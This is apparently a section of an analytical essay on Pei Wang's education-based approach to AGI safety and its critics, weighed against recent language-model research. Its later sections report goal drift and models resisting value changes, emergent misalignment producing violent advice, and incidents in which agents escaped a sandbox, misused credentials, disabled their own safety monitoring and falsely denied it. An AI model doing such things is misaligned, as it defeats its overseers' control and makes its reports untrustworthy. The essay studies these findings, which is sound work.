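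The paper argues against mathematical guarantees on the grounds that nobody can predict an adaptive system's behaviour over the middle to long term, even with the full source code. If so, good behaviour during early education is also limited evidence of how the system will behave years later. The paper is four pages long and reports no experiments, so it leaves open how much early education would protect against later experience.

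Wang told Muehlhauser that educating an AI by controlling its experience "cannot guarantee safety" either. He said that initial goals matter even though they may not stay dominant, and that researchers should always do their best to make AI safer. He would even give an AI rules in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional laws that forbid robots to harm people, but the AI could revise them through experience, like its other beliefs and goals. He writes that, as any parent knows, a friendly child is usually the product of education, but one should still be prepared for surprises.

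### Four kinds of growth

A plan to watch an AI and stop when it becomes worrying would leave too little time to watch if the AI could go from infancy to overwhelming power in an afternoon. Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, argue that this won't happen. They distinguish four ways a system's problem-solving capability could change over time.

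| Type | Capability over time | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| B | Stays constant | Traditional computer programs |
| P | Rises towards a ceiling, ever more slowly | Most machine learning algorithms |
| G | Rises at a steady rate with no ceiling | Many AGI projects, including NARS |
| R | Rises exponentially, as does its rate of growth | Nothing that the authors think anyone can build |

The R-type is the runaway case behind the idea of a singularity, a point after which machines advance beyond human comprehension. It requires a system to keep improving the mechanism by which it learns. The paper points out that self-modifying code is nothing special, since languages such as Lisp and Prolog have allowed it for decades and programmers can get the same effects by changing data. Trying many new designs and keeping the best would be risky and take too much time and memory. The paper compares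 this with biology. A person learns quickly, but the mechanisms of the human mind are mostly innate and change substantially only through evolution. Evolution is slow, and a bad change usually kills the individual.

These are good reasons to think that redesigning itself would be resource-intensive and dangerous for a single machine. They apply less to a laboratory that tests many designs on copies and discards the failures, because no failure has to end the project. The G-type would give people more warning than the R-type, but capability that grows steadily with no ceiling will eventually pass any fixed level, and steady growth can still be fast.

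The authors nevertheless expect AGI to be at roughly the same level as human intelligence, because they define "intelligence" as the general mechanism of adaptation, not the range of problems a system can solve. They accept that AGI and humans may be good at different things. They also expect AGI to remain comprehensible and controllable, since people will have to understand the principles of intelligence to build it. But no one could predict from those principles alone what goals a particular NARS will have after ten years of experience.

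### Others who give up on guarantees

Goertzel and Pitt agree with Wang that nobody can guarantee friendliness, and propose to "bias the odds" so that a new AGI is much more likely than not to be friendly. Several of their nine methods would suit Wang well, such as matching moral instruction to the system's stage of development and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. But Goertzel and Pitt still put considerable effort into designing the AGI's goals, and propose giving it a stable, hierarchical goal system. Wang doubts that any goal will stay at the top of such a hierarchy, so for him this could be at most a starting point.

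Minai (2025), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, reaches a similar position in *Bounded Alignment* from the study of animals and humans. He argues that complete alignment with human wishes is impossible even in principle for a generally intelligent agent. A robot waiter or nursing attendant will meet situations its makers didn't foresee, so it needs autonomy, imagination and lifelong learning, and those abilities also allow it to deceive and disobey. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour could wear away with experience. He thinks the best we can hope for is behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time, which is about what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

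Like Wang, Minai wants values to be part of an agent's learning from the beginning. He compares the usual practice of training a model on vast amounts of data and correcting its behaviour afterwards to trying to civilise an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values in stages, so that each new ability develops under values the agent already has. But he would also consider building in some features that cannot be changed, and he wants AGI to resemble biological minds closely enough for people to understand it.

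Minai is also much gloomier. He thinks even a modest agent might be able to keep making itself more capable, and that people may eventually be no more able to constrain such agents than chimpanzees can constrain us. So two people can agree that guarantees are impossible and that values have to be taught early, and still disagree about how dangerous the result will be, largely because they differ on how capable they expect the agents to become.

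### Value lock-in

Some writers on the long-term future fear "value lock-in", in which whoever controls advanced AI uses it to fix their own values permanently. Wang does not use the phrase in the dialogue, in *Safe Baby AGI*, or in the online book's sections on goals and education. He disputes the assumption that designers can keep an AI's goals stable, whereas people who fear lock-in worry that someone might succeed at something similar.

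Wang's view seems to bear on that fear, though this is an inference and not his own argument. If the goals of adaptive machines change with experience, a dictator who relied on them to enforce his values forever would face the same problem as a designer of Friendly AI, since the machines might develop other goals.

This offers little comfort, because on Wang's own account engineers can copy an educated system's memory into a new one. The dictator could regularly replace his machines with copies of a loyal original. He could also leave much of the enforcement to ordinary programs, whose goals don't change.

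### Wang's statements since 2023

Wang's recent public remarks are mostly about what counts as AGI. In *Tech companies want to build artificial general intelligence* (2024), an Associated Press story in The Star, he says that mainstream research turned away from AI's original, more ambitious vision. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he calls it "simply impossible" to write one regulation that fits every definition of AGI. He adds that the choice of definition could affect whether responsibility for a system's actions falls on its developers, the people who compiled its training data, the user or the machine itself. He is warning about vague terms, which leaves open whether he would support a well-defined rule.

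Wang may have softened a little on language models. The 2018 paper stated flatly that mainstream AI would not naturally develop into AGI. A more recent Temple University podcast, Owl Byte's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang*, covers the question again. According to host Alex Pang's summary, Wang says that whether language models can lead to AGI is actively debated, and he discusses how NARS could complement deep learning.

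There is no sign that Wang has changed his mind about safety. His list of selected papers, which he has updated since the start of 2025, still describes *Safe Baby AGI* this way: "Education is the most important way to make AGI safe". His *Interviews* page still directs readers to the 2012 dialogue for his views on the subject. None of these recent remarks addresses whether language models are dangerous, or whether their training counts as education in his sense.

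## The replies to Wang, and the evidence on each disagreement

Muehlhauser answered Wang point by point in 2012, and readers of their dialogue added their own objections. Neither side had much evidence then. Researchers can now test some of the claims on language models, which learn by adjusting billions of numbers to predict text and increase their reward. These models are not NARS, so the results are evidence about Wang's general claims about adaptive machines, not about his design.

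### Which machines the argument covers

Wang objected that the Singularity Institute's conclusions were about agents like AIXI. Muehlhauser replied that they covered any agent good at achieving goals. He and his colleague Anna Salamon had defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to bring about what one prefers. They defined an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses people at this in virtually every domain of interest. A system under AIKR could meet that description just as an approximation of AIXI could. Muehlhauser also asked Wang whether he really thought nobody would ever build such a machine, and whether humans were close to a natural ceiling.

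Wang never addressed the question about the ceiling. He had already objected that such a broad notion covers designs too different to share any interesting conclusion. He has a point, since two systems can be equally good at getting results and still handle their goals differently. But Muehlhauser's definition is more useful for judging danger, because losing a contest with a machine is just as bad for people if the machine doesn't meet Wang's definition of intelligence.

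In 2018 Wang and his co-authors forecast that mainstream AI would not naturally grow into AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." A week later the AGI Society, of which Wang is vice chair, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. But the society pointed out that Brockman had offered no definition or test of AGI, and that no generally accepted test exists.

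ARC-AGI-3 is the test closest to Wang's idea of intelligence. It is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With the reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a special setup of this kind.

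ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is messier. Wang could add that the games don't test his real-time condition, because they wait for the player's move, and that nobody can introduce a new kind of task partway through. Still, a program that learns an unknown game in fewer moves than most people need is adapting to its experience, at least while the game lasts.

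Wang's forecast therefore holds, if at all, only for his own narrow sense of AGI. On Muehlhauser's definition, mainstream AI has come much closer to AGI than Wang expected. And if today's most capable systems don't count as intelligent in that narrow sense, Wang's account of how intelligent machines behave may not apply to the machines people have to make safe.

### Whether goals last

Muehlhauser accepted that experience changes an agent's instrumental goals but denied that it would change an advanced agent's final goals. He relied on Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it will do more to achieve them later if it still has them. Omohundro's chess robot, for instance, would resist anyone who tried to make it care about draughts instead. Muehlhauser concluded that one can predict what a capable machine will achieve without predicting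 its moves. If its only final goal were to finish Super Mario Bros. within 30 minutes, one could be fairly confident that it would.

Some readers thought Wang had blurred final and instrumental goals. One gave the example of somebody who drops a PhD to start a business, which changes the plan but not the hope for a happy life behind it. The complaint is only partly fair. Wang sorts goals by where they came from and Bostrom by why the agent wants them now, so a goal can be derived in Wang's sense and final in Bostrom's. The household robot's desire for praise is both once the goal it was derived from is gone. But Wang still needs to explain why an agent would let this happen.

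The best answer is that the agent may not notice its goals changing. Wang told Muehlhauser that he couldn't access Bostrom's paper but guessed that it made extra assumptions. It does assume that the agent can foresee the change and stop it. Bostrom also lists exceptions. For example, an agent might change its final goals to win the trust of partners, or drop part of them because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. NARS discards goals for a similar reason, but without first working out what it will lose.

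Both accounts could also be true of the same machine at different times. A NARS that had seen forgotten goals go unmet might derive the goal of keeping reminders of the ones it still had. It would then protect whatever goals it had by that time, including the goal of getting praise. Its makers would lose control of its goals early on and find them hard to change later, which is worse than either drift or stability alone.

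Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language model agents, which choose actions over many steps, drift from the goals they are given. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pressed it towards the opposite goal, though none ordered it to switch. The drift score measures how much smaller a share of its budget the model invested in line with its instructions than in a run without this pressure, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the maximum). When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling them to ignore everything else reduced the drift significantly.

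A second experiment comes closer to goal alienation. The models had to pursue profit first, only as a means, and go back to cutting emissions once the fund met a set target. After only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially. Under added pressure, it usually named something like profit when asked its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to cutting emissions even after 64 quarters. Across 240 runs it never put new money into the wrong stocks, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few it should have sold.

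This resembles a means turning into an end, but the cause seems to differ from the one Wang describes. NARS loses the original goal, whereas these models had it in their instructions throughout. Arike and colleagues found that a long stretch of meaningless filler generally produced much less drift than an equally long record of pursuing profit. They suspect the models were copying their own earlier behaviour, though they call part of the evidence only suggestive.

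In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters, except in the older GPT-4o mini. They then had each newer model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem, and kept pursuing profit when the researchers changed the instructed goal from profit to emissions after 15 quarters. Arike and colleagues also note that some language models try to stop people from changing their values even when no prompt tells them to, which fits Bostrom's argument.

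So an agent's history can override a goal plainly stated in its instructions, as Wang would expect. How often this happens depends on the model, and newer models have drifted less. Experiments of a few dozen steps can't show what happens over years. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also points out that evaluators have no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. An agent that rightly changes its priorities because of new intelligence can look like one that has misread its orders.

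Further training can change a model's conduct much more drastically. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

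Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. When one of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, it wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. The misbehaviour emerged late in training, and in five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Domingues and colleagues tested 8 models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in quite different ways. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

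### Whether upbringing can do the work

If brief training on bad code can change a model this much, teaching is a powerful tool for its first teachers and for anyone who trains it later. Good behavior beforehand gave no obvious protection. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that initially behaved best deteriorated most, although they warn that such models may simply be more sensitive to any further training.

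Yudkowsky had raised a more basic doubt in 2008. His *Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from a science-fiction plot in which the heroes take the lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids and install it in their own ship. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thought people who propose to raise an AI lovingly make the same mistake. Gentle care usually makes a puppy friendly but does little for a crocodile, and a kind upbringing shapes a child only because the child is built to respond to it.

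What the household robot takes from its lessons depends partly on the goals it starts with. A child who is praised for sharing usually likes the praise. The robot learns only that praise follows sharing, which gives it a reason to share only if it already wants praise or something that praise leads to. Wang could reply that NARS has machinery for responding to experience, and that this is what makes it intelligent, but that machinery isn't enough, because he also holds that the core of the system is morally neutral. Someone has to design the starting goals, so education can't replace design as completely as Wang's contrast between the two suggests.

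Educating an AI also requires that it can't do much harm while it is learning. *Safe Baby AGI* relied on the idea that a baby AGI could neither charm its keepers nor hide its abilities. OpenAI's reports suggest that current models are less harmless during development. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company published six cases in September 2026, the first under a new disclosure framework. They involved unreleased models in training or evaluation. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. A more serious case had become public in July, as Axios (2026) recalls in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a sandbox,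 an enclosed computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described further cases, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The same month, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

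These reports partly support Wang's approach. OpenAI caught some of the misbehaviour before release and could learn from it, much as he expected researchers to learn from baby AGIs. It is also hard to judge how common such incidents are without a count of the runs that went well. But some of these models were strong enough to break into another company's systems, and it could take OpenAI months to find or disclose what an agent had done.

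Wang's supporters could say that nobody raised these models properly. Their makers trained them first and corrected their behaviour afterwards, the practice Minai criticised. That may be right, but the gradual education Wang has in mind has not yet produced a comparable system to judge it by. Testing models before release wouldn't settle the matter either. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved again when given the right cue.

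### Whether safety research can start now, and whether to slow down

Wang held that nobody can learn to make AGI safe before knowing how to build it. Muehlhauser answered with a list of open problems, most of which he thought researchers could work on without that knowledge. One was finding out what people want. Nobody can tell an AI to do what humans want without knowing what that is, and philosophers and computer scientists can study the question regardless of which AGI design eventually succeeds. Wang ended the dialogue without discussing the list. He may have expected little from this item, given his doubts about human consensus, but doubting that a problem has a solution is no reason to postpone work on it until AGI exists.

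More recent work supports Muehlhauser on timing and Wang on method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So safety research can make progress before anyone settles what AGI is. But this progress came from experiments on working systems, as Wang said it would, and it required capable AI. The methods also may not carry over to much larger models. For example, emergent misalignment appeared consistently in the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested only above 200 billion parameters.

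Muehlhauser used bird flu to test Wang's argument about slowing down research, which was that higher safety could come only from "more research on all related topics". The virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered the H5N1 virus, and Muehlhauser asked whether scientists should now try to make it even deadlier to humans. He added that he was only testing the principle, not comparing AGI research to this in general. The test works because some research creates the danger it studies. One reader replied that virologists already knew a good deal about what makes flu dangerous, and that a fairer comparison would be telling Dmitri Ivanovsky, a founder of virology, in 1892 not to study viruses until he knew it was safe. That comparison was reasonable for AGI research in 2012, but it fits less well after the incidents of 2026.

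Another reader argued that if, as Wang claimed, nobody can design a safe AGI and raising one is at least as uncertain as raising a child, then building one sounds like a bad idea, because children "routinely grow up to be awful people". Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research but none to keep funding research on capabilities. Someone else answered that children mostly turn out average, and that an AI no worse than the average person would be good enough. In response, someone asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

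If people will use AGI as soon as they can build it, safety methods also have to be ready by then. Wang's plan to learn from baby AGIs can produce them in time only if those systems stay weak for long enough, but AI systems can improve quickly. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months.

At least one developer has since slowed down a little voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Wang's approach needs pauses of this kind, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this one would postpone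 dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
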